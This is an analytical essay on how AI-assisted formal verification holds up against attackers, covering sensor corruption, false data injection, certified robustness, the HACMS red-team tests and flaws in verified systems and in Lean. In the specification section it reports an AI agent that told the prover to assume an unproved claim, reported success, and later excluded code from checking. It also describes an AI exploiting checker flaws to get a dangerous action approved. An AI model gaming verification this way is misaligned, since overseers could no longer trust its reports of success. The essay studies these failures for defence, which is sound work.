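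Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-style kernel that, at 6,657 lines, is much closer in size to seL4. The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework. If both researchers worked on it full time, they verified about 12,000 lines per person-year, some 35 times seL4's rate. This somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because the researchers could start from an existing logic and an existing model of the processor. Their theorem also doesn't cover whether one program can read another's data.

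The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 for each line of the kernel. Nobody has to read it, because a small program checks it. People worked on the plan and the specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper, and they were closely involved in designing the intermediate specifications. The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official mathematical model of the processor, so the model needed checking as well as the code.

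Other measurements also show large savings on proofs. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an AI model produced two proofs of about 2,000 lines for about $140 each. A proof as long as CompCert's, which is about 50 times longer, would cost about $7,000 in model use if the price per line stayed the same. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports an average saving of 71.1% in human effort on systems software. That figure comes from a simulation in which the program received the first part of an expert's finished proof and had to complete the rest. A person starting from nothing might write a worse first part.

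### Does AI also make specifications cheaper?

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) offers some of the best evidence on the effort involved. AI agents wrote security software and its specifications, and a prover checked the software against the specifications. The supervisor wrote no code, specifications or proofs. One encryption component took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks of work for a junior developer. That is about 40 times faster, or 20 times if one counts the time spent reviewing and preparing the agents. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative only. The proof also covered only the absence of run-time errors, such as reading beyond the end of a list. The programming language defines those errors, so nobody had to specify what the component should compute.

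The faults that remained were mostly in the specifications. In one program, the agent combined the ingredients of an encryption key in the wrong order. Every proof succeeded because no specification mentioned the order, and the mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program. In the encryption component, one routine was correct only for the smallest version of the scheme, and official test data for the larger versions exposed the error. When another agent couldn't prove a claim, it instructed the prover to assume the claim and reported success. After the supervisor banned this, agents began excluding code from the check.

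Bursuc and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they inspected a sample of successful solutions. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Weak specifications make proofs easier, so a high success rate can hide them. For instance, a firewall that blocks everything satisfies the requirement that no forbidden packet gets through.

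AI therefore saves much more effort in drafting a specification than in establishing that it is right. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes the same distinction between producing proofs and trusting them. The reviewers in *Just Type It in Isabelle!* spent their time comparing the theorem statements with the original paper, since the machine had already checked the proofs.

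Threat models are likely to benefit least. Philipp could test his software against official data and against OpenSSH, which other people had written independently. An engineer who lists what an attacker can do has no such reference. The closest substitute is a red team, and ARIA expects to pay £2–3 million for one, nearly as much as the £2.5–3.5 million for each project that builds and verifies software. A building team typically has two to four people and can spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week cycle.

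Suppose a project needs two person-years for the specification and threat model and eight for the proofs. If AI cuts the proof work by a factor of 30, the proofs take about a quarter of a person-year, and the whole project still takes about 2.3. The specification and threat model then make up nearly 90% of the work, up from 20%.

### Why a lying computer costs more than a broken one

Owners often keep copies of important records on several servers so that the system keeps working if some of them fail. They need 2f + 1 servers to tolerate f crashes, but 3f + 1 to tolerate f servers that an attacker controls, because those servers can send false messages rather than just stop responding.

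Suppose a grid company records which lines have repair crews working on them, and operators must consult the record before switching a line on. They can't wait for every server to reply, since a crashed one never will. With n servers, of which f may fail, they have to act on n − f replies. Any two groups of n − f servers have at least

2(n − f) − n = n − 2f

members in common. If servers can only crash, one common member is enough to pass on the record, so n − 2f must be at least 1, and n must be at least 2f + 1. If f of the common members may be lying, there must be at least f + 1 of them, so that one is honest. That gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

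Suppose f = 1 and there are three servers, A, B and C. An operator stores a note that a crew is working on line 7. A and B confirm, but the message to C is delayed. Later, another operator asks about line 7 and gets replies only from B and C, because A is now slow. B would normally return the note, but an attacker who controls B can make it reply that there is none. C never received the note, so the operator switches on a line that people are repairing. An attacker who also controls the network can cause both delays.

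With a fourth server, D, the first operator waits for three confirmations and the second waits for three replies. At least two servers are in both groups, and at least one of them is honest. If the operators sign and date their notes, a captured server can hide a note but can't forge one, so one honest copy is enough to stop the second operator.

The water plant could work with 2f + 1 sensors because a trusted controller reads them all directly at the same moment, so it doesn't have to depend on what one group of sensors has stored about an earlier message.

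Maintaining different versions of the software may cost more than adding servers. Surviving two captured servers takes seven servers instead of five, but if all seven run the same software, an attacker who finds one flaw can capture them all. To reduce that risk, the owner needs several different versions, each with its own updates and trained staff. Proving the shared software correct could reduce the number of versions needed, but then all the servers would depend on the proof's assumptions.

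### The price of caution

A cautious defence also reduces usable capacity even when nobody is attacking. Suppose a city has three identical power lines that share the load equally, each able to carry 100 MW. If the supply must survive the loss of any one line, the three can carry 200 MW between them. If it must survive the loss of any two, they can carry only 100 MW, half as much. With ten lines, the same extra protection reduces capacity only from 900 MW to 800 MW. Caution therefore takes away the least capacity where there is already a lot of spare equipment.

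One measure of how much an action filter restricts the defender is the share of the defender's actions it still permits. In the five-host network, removing the limit on the attacker's destructive actions cut that share by more than a third, but the defender kept only about 12% fewer hosts clean. The filter mostly forbade actions the defender could do without. The average share can also rise without the defender gaining a permitted action in any situation. This happened when Hsain and Almuhammadi removed the forgotten link, because eighty tightly restricted situations became impossible to reach and dropped out of the average.

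An owner should therefore measure the value of the work that the filter stops. If a DNA company receives 50,000 harmless orders a year and its model refuses 1% of them, paying a specialist £200 to clear each of the 500 refused orders costs £100,000 a year. If nobody may overrule the model, those orders go unfilled, and one delayed vaccine could matter more than all the other refused orders combined. Filtering can also limit the protective system itself. The laboratory drone's supervisor rejected more than nine in ten of the AI's commands, so the owner of such a system would be paying for an AI that rarely controls the drone.

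Engineers can recover some of the lost service by refining the model only where it overstates what an attacker can do. The solver finds an attack that defeats every permitted plan, and an engineer checks whether a real attacker could carry it out. If not, the engineer adds the missing detail, such as a locked door between two rooms, and runs the solver again. Each round takes expert time and adds states to the model, which increases the computing needed.

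Refinement also tempts designers to assume a weaker attacker than the evidence supports. Removing one of the attacker's options never shrinks the winning region, so a designer whose filter blocks too much can try to make it block less by removing options. Removing an attack is justified if something like a locked door prevents it, but not if the aim is to recover revenue lost from blocked orders. Verification doesn't reveal which reason the designer had. Owners can guard against this by recording the evidence for each removal and having someone who isn't responsible for the lost revenue approve it.

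## Can attackers turn protective actions against the defender?

A cautious defence blocks some harmless work even when nobody is attacking, and an attacker can deliberately make it block more. For example, many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords to stop thieves from guessing. Anyone who knows a customer's username can therefore lock that customer out by repeatedly entering wrong passwords.

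An attacker can exploit a defence by provoking a needless action, by feeding false readings to the sensors so that the defender sees no reason to act, or by disabling the safety equipment before causing an accident. Attackers have tried to disable safety equipment at least once, and probably twice.

### Industroyer and Triton

On 17 December 2016, almost a year after the attack on Ukraine's distribution companies, a transmission substation near Kyiv lost power. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, puts the loss at about 200 MW for an hour, roughly a fifth of the city's consumption. According to E-ISAC and SANS, the Slovak security firm ESET found malware that it named Industroyer, and thought it highly probable that the attackers had used it there. The 2015 attackers opened breakers by remote control, whereas Industroyer worked partly by itself. The conference paper *Anatomy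 of an attack* (2019) calls its direct effects "rather unimpressive" compared with what it could have done.

*CRASHOVERRIDE*, a webinar by the security company Dragos that uses the company's own name for the malware, describes the blackout as a precursor to a more ambitious attack. According to Dragos, the attackers tried to disable protective equipment in the final phase, which could have led to physical destruction. SecurityWeek reports that the malware included a tool aimed at protective relays. Another part of the malware deleted files to slow the recovery.

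Crews rushing to restore power could then have completed the attack themselves by switching on equipment that no working relay protected, which a fault could have destroyed. The final phase failed, so Joe Slowik, a Dragos analyst, inferred these aims from the attackers' tools and the order in which they used them. In the Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*, he says they were "looking to do more than turn the lights off for a few hours".

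The evidence about the Triton malware is stronger. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers that start an emergency shutdown at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Hart Energy reports that the British government placed the plant in Saudi Arabia. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment alleging that the attackers designed the malware to stop the safety system from working while it appeared to run normally. No court had tested the indictment's claims.

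The malware contained mistakes. Several controllers detected an anomaly and the plant shut itself down, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The indictment lists two emergency shutdowns, and the FBI says the attackers used the malware in June and again in August. If the first shutdown followed the June attack, as the dates suggest, it did not lead the plant to discover the intruders. After the August attack, the attackers broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

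The plant was lucky that the attackers made mistakes, but its design also helped. The controllers stopped the plant when they found a problem, and a stopped petrochemical plant loses money but is usually much safer than one running without protection. The shutdown would have suited an attacker who only wanted to halt production. A power grid has no equivalent safe state, because a shutdown is the harm its operators are trying to prevent.

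A disabled safety system is also hard to notice, because even a working one does nothing on most days. Suppose a plant tests its system once a year and has a real emergency about once in ten years. If an attacker silently disables the system just after a test, there is a nearly 10% chance of an emergency before the next test, even if the attacker does nothing more.

The FBI recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks, locking the controllers in cabinets and sounding an alarm whenever a controller's key switch is set to accept new programs. These measures limit the attacker's access in ways the owner can enforce.

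### How many sensors does the attacker need?

A working safety controller can still act on false readings. Suppose a plant has three pressure sensors and must shut down if the pressure gets too high. The designer has to choose how many sensors must report high pressure before the controller shuts the plant down.

| Sensors that must report high pressure | Sensors an attacker must corrupt to force a needless shutdown | Sensors he must corrupt to block a necessary one |
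|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 3 |
| Any two | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 |

Each change that makes a needless shutdown harder to provoke makes a necessary one easier to block. In general, with p sensors and a rule that k must agree, the attacker needs k sensors to force a shutdown and p − k + 1 to block one. If he can corrupt q sensors, the plant is safe from both attacks only if

k ≥ q + 1 and p − k + 1 ≥ q + 1.

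Adding the two conditions gives p ≥ 2q + 1, the same minimum that the water plant needed for its level sensors. With three sensors, one of which is corrupted, only a rule requiring any two to agree meets both conditions. An attacker who controls two sensors can shut down the plant or keep it running, whichever does more damage.

More sophisticated methods can't beat this limit. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) studies linear systems in which an attacker can replace the readings of a limited number of sensors with any values. It proves that no method can recover the system's true state if half the sensors or more are corrupted, even with a long history of readings.

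For example, suppose the three pressure sensors read 10, 10 and 20. Either the pressure is 10 and one reading is false, or it is 20 and two are false. If the attacker could control two sensors, the readings can't settle which is true, and waiting doesn't help because he can keep falsifying them. A controller can't avoid the problem by acting without working out the true state. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that if any controller can steer the system back to its target quickly enough despite q corrupted sensors, then the state can be recovered despite them.

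They assume that the devices that receive the controller's commands still carry them out. If the attacker controls those devices too, in general no controller can keep the system stable. Extra sensors would therefore not have stopped Triton, which reached the controllers themselves.

### False readings that agree with each other

Some systems with many sensors can't tolerate even one corrupted sensor. Suppose a substation takes in 100 MW and sends out 40 MW on one line and 60 MW on another. Each line has a meter, and a third meter measures the total intake.

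If an attacker changes the first reading to 70, the operator can see that something is wrong, because 70 and 60 don't add up to 100. But the operator can't correct the error, because any one of the meters could be at fault. The lines might be carrying 40 and 60 MW, 70 and 30, or 70 and 60.

If the attacker changes the intake reading to 130 as well, the readings agree again and the operator has no reason to doubt them. When the first line can safely carry only 65 MW, the operator now believes it is overloaded and cuts off customers unnecessarily. The attacker can also use the same two meters to hide a real overload, making the line appear to carry 40 MW when it is carrying 70, so that nobody acts while it overheats.

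Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the same trick works on whole grids. They had published a first version in 2009. Control centres use state estimation, a calculation that finds the grid conditions that best fit all the meter readings. In its simplified linear form, the model is

z = Hx + e,

where z lists the readings, x the unknown conditions and e the meters' errors. The matrix H describes how the conditions determine the readings. From the estimate x̂, the computer works out what the meters should have read, and it raises an alarm if the total mismatch, the length of z − Hx̂, exceeds a threshold.

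An attacker who knows H can choose any false change c in the grid's conditions and add Hc to the readings. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the new mismatch is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

exactly what it was before. The check looks for readings that disagree with one another, as the readings from faulty meters usually do, and these all agree. In the substation, c is an extra 30 MW on the first line, and Hc adds 30 to the first and third meters.

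The attacker usually needs to control only a few meters. On a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, controlling 10 meters was enough in most cases to give a chosen quantity a chosen false value. But the attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with every repair and is normally available only in control centres. He must also alter the meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or change their readings on the way to the control centre. Liu and colleagues add that experienced operators might notice something odd, and that the linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids. These are real obstacles, but smaller ones for intruders as patient as those of 2015.

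Fawzi and colleagues show that a defender can recover the state despite such false readings from any q sensors if and only if any two different states would give different readings on more than 2q sensors. In the substation, a change on one line shows up on only two meters, so the defender can't correct for even one corrupted meter. A change in pressure shows up on all three pressure sensors, so the defender can recover the pressure if one of them is corrupted.

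They also prove that almost every linear system reaches the maximum of just under half, provided the defender collects enough readings over time. Real systems can easily be exceptions. For example, if the loads on the substation's two lines each change at their own known rate, a change on one line never shows up on the other line's meter, so more readings don't help.

Their own test grid, with 14 buses and 35 sensors, is another exception. The general limit would be 17 corrupted sensors, but one sensor measures the position of a generator's rotor, and nobody can recover the state without it. If the attacker can corrupt that sensor, the defender can't tolerate even one corrupted sensor. The researchers assumed that he couldn't, and their fast method then recovered the state in all 200 simulations with up to four corrupted sensors, and in more than 90% of them with up to 12. But they chose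 the corrupted sensors at random, and a real attacker would choose the most damaging combination.

The true limit for a particular system is also hard to calculate. The straightforward method checks every combination of sensors, and 35 sensors have more than 34 billion combinations. A designer can instead decide which meters to protect. In the substation, if the attacker can't reach the two line meters, the operator can ignore the intake meter whenever it disagrees with them.

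### When the detector is a neural network

A defending AI often uses a neural network to decide, for instance, whether a camera image shows an intruder or whether a computer program is malicious. Small, carefully chosen changes to the input can reverse the network's answer.

A very simple detector might multiply each of 10,000 input values by either 1 or −1, add up the results and raise an alarm if the total exceeds 50. Random noise that moves every value up or down by 0.01 typically changes the total by about 1. Testing with random noise would therefore make this detector look very reliable, even though an attacker who knows which values count positively can choose the direction of each 0.01 change and shift the total by 100.

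Deep networks have the same weakness, which two groups discovered independently more than a decade ago (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). Developers responded with adversarial training, in which the network learns from the most harmful input changes they can find. This makes networks harder to fool but guarantees nothing, because a better search may find changes that the training missed. Most other defences of this kind worked against known attacks and then failed against stronger or better-tuned ones.

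Researchers therefore turned to certified robustness, a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the network's answer for a particular input. Checking this exactly is NP-complete for common types of network. Two methods that need less computation now give the best results for changes measured by Euclidean distance, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

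Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. A clearer majority lets it certify that the result will hold under larger changes to the input. It works with any network, but it is slow and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

The other limits how fast the network's scores can change when the input changes. This limit, L, is called the Lipschitz constant. The certified distance is

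(highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2).

If L is 1 and a detector scores "malicious" at 5.0 and "harmless" at 3.6, the certified distance is about 0.99. The calculation takes one run of the network and its guarantee doesn't depend on chance, but the designers have to build the network so that L is small and known.

Most networks of this kind used to have at most 32 million adjustable values. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them up to between one and two billion. On ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, the share of images both classified correctly and certified at a distance of 1 rose by up to 8%.

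A distance of 1 is small. A typical test image has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. If each value runs from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a distance of 1 can change one value across its full range, or all 150,528 values by about 0.003 each, which is less than one step between the 256 brightness levels on an ordinary screen.

Such a certificate helps when the attacker has to keep the input almost unchanged. Someone who disguises a malicious program can rewrite most of it, as long as it still does its job. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same for similar inputs, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, a network that is confidently wrong about an input will stay wrong for everything close to it. And because the published scores are averages over test images, they are a poor guide to how a network would do against an attacker who looks for inputs it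 can't certify.

These results mostly don't cover the large language models behind many AI agents. Those models depend on a mechanism called attention, which Hu and colleagues avoided because its Lipschitz constant is hard to bound.

A gatekeeper could refuse to act on any answer that lacks a large enough certificate. But an attacker can then send inputs that the detector can't certify, and the defender still has to decide what to do about them.

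### Harm from acting and harm from doing nothing

Ammann suggests that a specification could put an upper limit on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", meaning compared with what would have happened if the defender had done nothing. Write h(act, s) for the probability of harm if the defender acts in situation s, and h(nothing, s) for the probability if it does nothing. The limit is then

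h(act, s) − h(nothing, s) ≤ ε.

The comparison makes sense because a defender often has to act when things are already going wrong. If a storm has already made some harm likely, an absolute limit could rule out every action, including the one that would save the most people.

However, a defender that never acts always meets this limit, because the difference is then zero. A second limit has to apply whenever the defender does nothing:

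h(nothing, s) − h(act, s) ≤ δ.

These two limits form a two-sided specification. ARIA's programme could include the second limit among its performance requirements, since Ammann wants the main controller, its monitor and its backup certified together for safety, robustness and performance. The five-computer network had a simpler specification, which required the defender to protect the data while keeping at least three computers running.

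If the defender knows the situation, it can always meet both limits, because acting and doing nothing can't each be worse than the other. An attacker who corrupts the sensors can prevent the defender from knowing the situation. The defender then needs a choice that meets both limits in every situation that fits the readings.

Suppose an alarm indicates a short circuit in a substation that supplies a hospital, and the defender can't tell whether the alarm is real. Isolating the substation prevents any harm from the fault but leaves the hospital on its backup generators. The table gives the probability of serious harm, with ε and δ both set to 5 percentage points.

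| Hospital's backup generators | Isolate | Do nothing, alarm false | Do nothing, alarm real | Choice that meets both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both working | 2% | 0% | 30% | Isolate |
| One out of service | 15% | 0% | 30% | None |
| Both out of service | 40% | 0% | 30% | Do nothing |

With both generators working, the defender should isolate the substation at every alarm, because the unnecessary harm is at most 2 points. An attacker who can forge alarms can exploit this. After 35 forged alarms, the chance that at least one has led to serious harm is about half. The specification also needs a limit on total harm over a year, or on how many times the defender can act before a person investigates.

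With one generator out of service, isolating breaks the first limit if the alarm is false, and doing nothing breaks the second if the alarm is real. A gatekeeper cannot enforce both limits, because it would have to block both choices, and blocking the isolation means doing nothing. The designer has to decide in advance which limit may be broken, and an attacker who learns the decision can plan around it.

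When both generators are out, the specification selects doing nothing. That is the better choice, but it still leaves the hospital with a 30% chance of serious harm if the fault is real. Both limits only compare one choice with the other, so the better choice satisfies them even when both are terrible. To put the hospital in this position, an attacker who can cause a fault only has to wait until the generators are under repair.

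The attacker can also exploit the comparison with doing nothing. The gatekeeper has to estimate h(nothing, s) from its readings, so false readings can make doing nothing look disastrous. In the substation with three meters, a forged overload would make cutting off customers look like the lesser harm, and the gatekeeper would approve the cutoff with a valid proof.

An absolute limit, say 5% on harm from any cause, would at least expose the problem, because neither choice would meet it when a generator is out. But once the alarm sounds, it is too late to find a better option. The designer can treat the situation as a state in a safety game and work backwards to rules that apply before any attack. The hospital might have to hire a mobile generator before it sends one of its own for repair, and the grid company might have to provide a second supply line.

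The defender can also get better information. A relay that measures the current on site, with no network connection, can distinguish a real short circuit from a forged alarm, so the defender knows which column of the table applies. This doesn't help when the fault is real and both generators are out. In that case, only a power supply that the same attacker can't reach would reduce the harm.

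## What has happened when verified systems were attacked?

A proof depends on its assumptions, and skilled attackers look for assumptions that are false. Between 2012 and 2017, the US military's research agency, DARPA, paid one group of researchers to rebuild vehicles with verified software and another group to attack them. The programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), produced some of the best evidence for verified defences.

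### The HACMS vehicles

*Starting 2017 off strong* (2017), from CSIRO, the Australian research agency that took part, lists four vehicles the researchers worked on: a small quadcopter drone, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, a small army robot and a heavy military truck.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a threat model in which attackers knew everything about a vehicle, including its design and source code, but had no physical access to it. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because one person can carry them out against many vehicles at once. To limit the work, the programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

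A red team of professional testers first had six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They took over the quadcopter in flight after instructing it to ignore its operator. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by researchers who worked on the programme, reports that in 2013 the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

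The builders then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software and proved three things about it:

- The software never reads or writes parts of memory that it shouldn't, which rules out a large family of attacks.
- The drone ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- The motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the drone.

The last guarantee doesn't cover messages that never arrive, so an attacker could still jam the radio.

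The red team received the rebuilt drone after 16 months. The team again had six weeks, the source code and all the design documents, but this time it failed to break in.

In the next, harder test, the builders added an unverified camera program running on Linux, an ordinary operating system, because owners of real vehicles can rarely replace all their old software. They used the verified seL4 kernel to confine the program to its own partition, a walled-off part of the computer. The testers received full administrator control inside that partition, as if they had already broken in. After another six weeks, they had neither escaped from the partition nor disturbed the vehicle's operation. In one flight they destroyed the camera program, and the drone kept flying.

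In February 2017, the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls. In 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker convention and challenged people there to steal it. According to the seL4 website, they failed.

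These are strong results, because the testers had broken into the same vehicles before they were rebuilt. But the builders did much more than add proofs. They also added credential checks and a real-time operating system, which guarantees timely responses, to a quadcopter that originally had no security at all. Nobody gave a similar team the same money to rebuild the drone without proofs, so the tests can't show how much of the improvement came from verification. The testers had six weeks per round, while the intruders in Ukraine may have studied their targets for six months or more.

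The proofs didn't cover the whole helicopter. Researchers had proved that seL4 keeps programs apart, but they relied on an informal argument to get from that proof to the helicopter's safety. The networking software was ordinary code. The designers accepted this because the messages were encrypted, so an attacker who captured the network component could alter or block messages but couldn't forge a valid command.

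### What the red team still found

DARPA's *HACMS* says that the red team's attacks on the rebuilt helicopter failed and that nobody has hacked it since. The red team's final report on the programme as a whole, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but says that vulnerabilities remained at the end.

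Some of the flaws were in the specifications. The testers got an air vehicle to leave its geofence, a software boundary it was supposed to stay inside. They also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had used a poor model of how quickly it could slow down.

A small calculation shows how a correct proof can allow such a crash. Suppose a truck travels at 10 metres per second, and the model assumes that its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

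v² / 2a = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres,

so the verified controller may wait until the truck is 10 metres from an obstacle. If the brakes really manage only 3, the truck needs 16.7 metres, and it hits the obstacle at about 6.3 metres per second. Every step of the proof is still valid. An attacker can cause the crash by putting an obstacle in front of the truck on a wet day.

Other vulnerabilities were in communications, much of which DARPA had ruled out of scope early in the programme. The rest arose because people who weren't experts in the verification tools thought the tools guaranteed more than they did.

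DARPA and Draper Laboratory may be counting different things. DARPA's account is about whether anyone could take over the helicopter, while Draper also counted ways to make a vehicle do harm with its software intact. Draper's count matters more for protective actions, because an attacker who wants a substation to cut off a hospital's power doesn't have to control the relay if he can get it to act on a bad model.

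### Bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar and found 16 bugs. These research systems keep copies of data like the grid company's repair records on several servers, and each has a computer-checked proof. The researchers read the code, tampered with the network and disks, and checked whether a bug in one system also appeared in the others.

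| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not stop a server from carrying out a repeated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, the tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disks | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |

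The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, although they looked specifically for them. Even mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs, so the proofs had removed a real source of trouble. The bugs were in connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools that typically amounted to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted computing base (the hardware, software and assumptions that a proof takes for granted).

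One of Chapar's bugs would matter to the grid company because it could erase a safety warning. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can deliver a message twice. If a server replaced the note "no crew on line 7" with "crew on line 7" and then received a second copy of the first note, it would switch back to "no crew on line 7".

Duplicate messages rarely occur by accident, but an attacker who controls the network can send one at any time. By my reading of the study's list, six of the 16 bugs appeared when a client sent unusual input or when messages were lost, repeated or split. An attacker can cause all of these conditions deliberately.

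The study covered only three research prototypes, and the number of bugs it missed is unknown. But its pattern of bugs matches earlier results for CompCert, a verified C compiler. Fisher and colleagues describe how John Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs in 2011. The bugs in CompCert were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. Testing that used about six years of computer time found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

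"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) presents a testing program, based on its findings, that concentrates on the connecting code and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. An owner can also focus testing on that code before paying a red team, since the proof shows which parts don't need testing.

### A Wi-Fi proof that stopped too early

When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh encryption key. By 2017, researchers had proved this handshake secure, and it had gone 14 years without a successful attack. That year, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, by Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, showed that an attacker within radio range could weaken the encryption of devices that followed the standard correctly.

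The proof established that the key stays secret and that both sides know whom they share it with. Vanhoef and Piessens did not contradict either result, but the proof didn't model what happens when the device starts using the key. Its readers had assumed that a device would put each key into use only once, and the standard didn't ensure this.

Unlike the bugs in Chapar, this mistake was in the design, so even a perfect implementation would have contained it. Billions of devices used the handshake, which gave many people a motive to break it, yet it went years without a known attack. Such a record is therefore weak evidence of security.

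### Memory chips that break the model

Verified software also relies on values in memory staying the same until a program writes to them. On some memory chips, a program can disturb the electrical charge in cells near the ones it accesses, and so change data it has no permission to modify. Security researchers call this Rowhammer.

The seL4 proofs guarantee that no program can change another's data without permission, on the assumption that memory cells don't affect one another. Rowhammer violates that assumption, so it doesn't refute the proofs. HACMS excluded hardware attacks, so the red team's failure to escape from its partition isn't evidence that the vehicles would withstand Rowhammer.

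Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who argues for provably safe infrastructure, discussed Rowhammer in reply to Dickson's criticism of formal verification. He says the problem has worsened as manufacturers pack memory cells more tightly, and that attackers are winning against the countermeasures. He would prefer chips that provably behave like the digital model. For the many existing chips, he proposes a mathematical model of the electrical effect that AI could use to rewrite programs so they provably never cause it.

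Rewriting would work only if the owner could apply it to every program on the machine, including the attacker's. A power company can require this for its controllers, but a cloud provider that runs customers' programs would find it much harder.

Omohundro extends the point to physical engineering. A model of a steel beam may be accurate until someone tampers with the beam's manufacture. Engineers normally treat the variation between beams as random, but an adversary who can influence that variation can choose the weak ones. The model then has to include the ways they could make a beam fail.

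### AI tools against verified software

In 2026, AI tools began searching for these gaps. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment on lean-zip, a version of the common zlib compression library. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

Before an AI agent from Anthropic's Claude family attacked a partly verified Lean program, the experimenter removed the proofs and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up. The agent then ran about 106 million tests over some 19 hours, feeding the program altered and malformed files. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program depends on. It also found that a small malformed archive could crash the program through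 a file reader that nobody had proved anything about.

One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. That is a natural definition of correct compression, but it covers only files that lean-zip compressed, and an attacker would send other files. A specification for software that strangers can reach should therefore also cover what happens to malformed input.

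A more alarming fault was in the proof checker's own ecosystem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports a flaw the company found while using the AI model GPT-5.6 to try out a code-review tool. Lean can evaluate a function by following its mathematical definition or by running compiled code. For one extreme input to a text-handling function, the two methods gave different answers. A proof that used both could derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Trail of Bits used this to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, a famously difficult result, in a few lines.

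The kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof, worked correctly. The false proof used an option that tells Lean to trust compiled code, which adds an assumption to the proof. Lean can list a proof's assumptions, and this one was on the list, but anyone who checked only whether Lean accepted the proof would have missed it.

This matters for a gatekeeper because its proofs come from an untrusted AI. If the gatekeeper checks only that Lean accepted the proof, the AI can exploit a flaw in the tools to get a dangerous action approved. The gatekeeper should reject any proof that relies on assumptions outside a short approved list. It could also run a second, independently written checker, a kind of safeguard that Trail of Bits supports.

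ARIA expects this pressure to grow because AI systems that search for proofs will also find any weakness in the checker. Its call for verified security software therefore lists the proof tools themselves among the things worth verifying.

### What does a security proof establish?

The mathematician Neal Koblitz and the cryptographer Alfred Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007) that the theorem-and-proof format often has limited relevance to the security of encryption and can mislead readers.

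Most proofs in this field are reductions. They show that anyone who could break the encryption could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard, such as factoring a very large number. The security guarantee therefore depends on that problem being hard, and its practical value depends on how efficiently an attack can be converted into a solution to the problem.

Suppose solving the hard problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, or about 38 million years on a machine that does a billion steps a second. The proof converts any attack into a solution that takes 2⁴⁰ times as long as the attack. It therefore rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁸⁰ / 2⁴⁰ = 2⁴⁰ steps, which the same machine can do in 18 minutes. The encryption may be far stronger, but the proof doesn't show it.

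Proofs can also be wrong. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a widely used method of preparing messages for encryption, together with a security argument. Many experts relied on the argument until Victor Shoup showed in 2001 that it had a gap. Other researchers then proved the most common version of the method secure, though their proof is less efficient at converting an attack on it into an attack on RSA, the underlying encryption.

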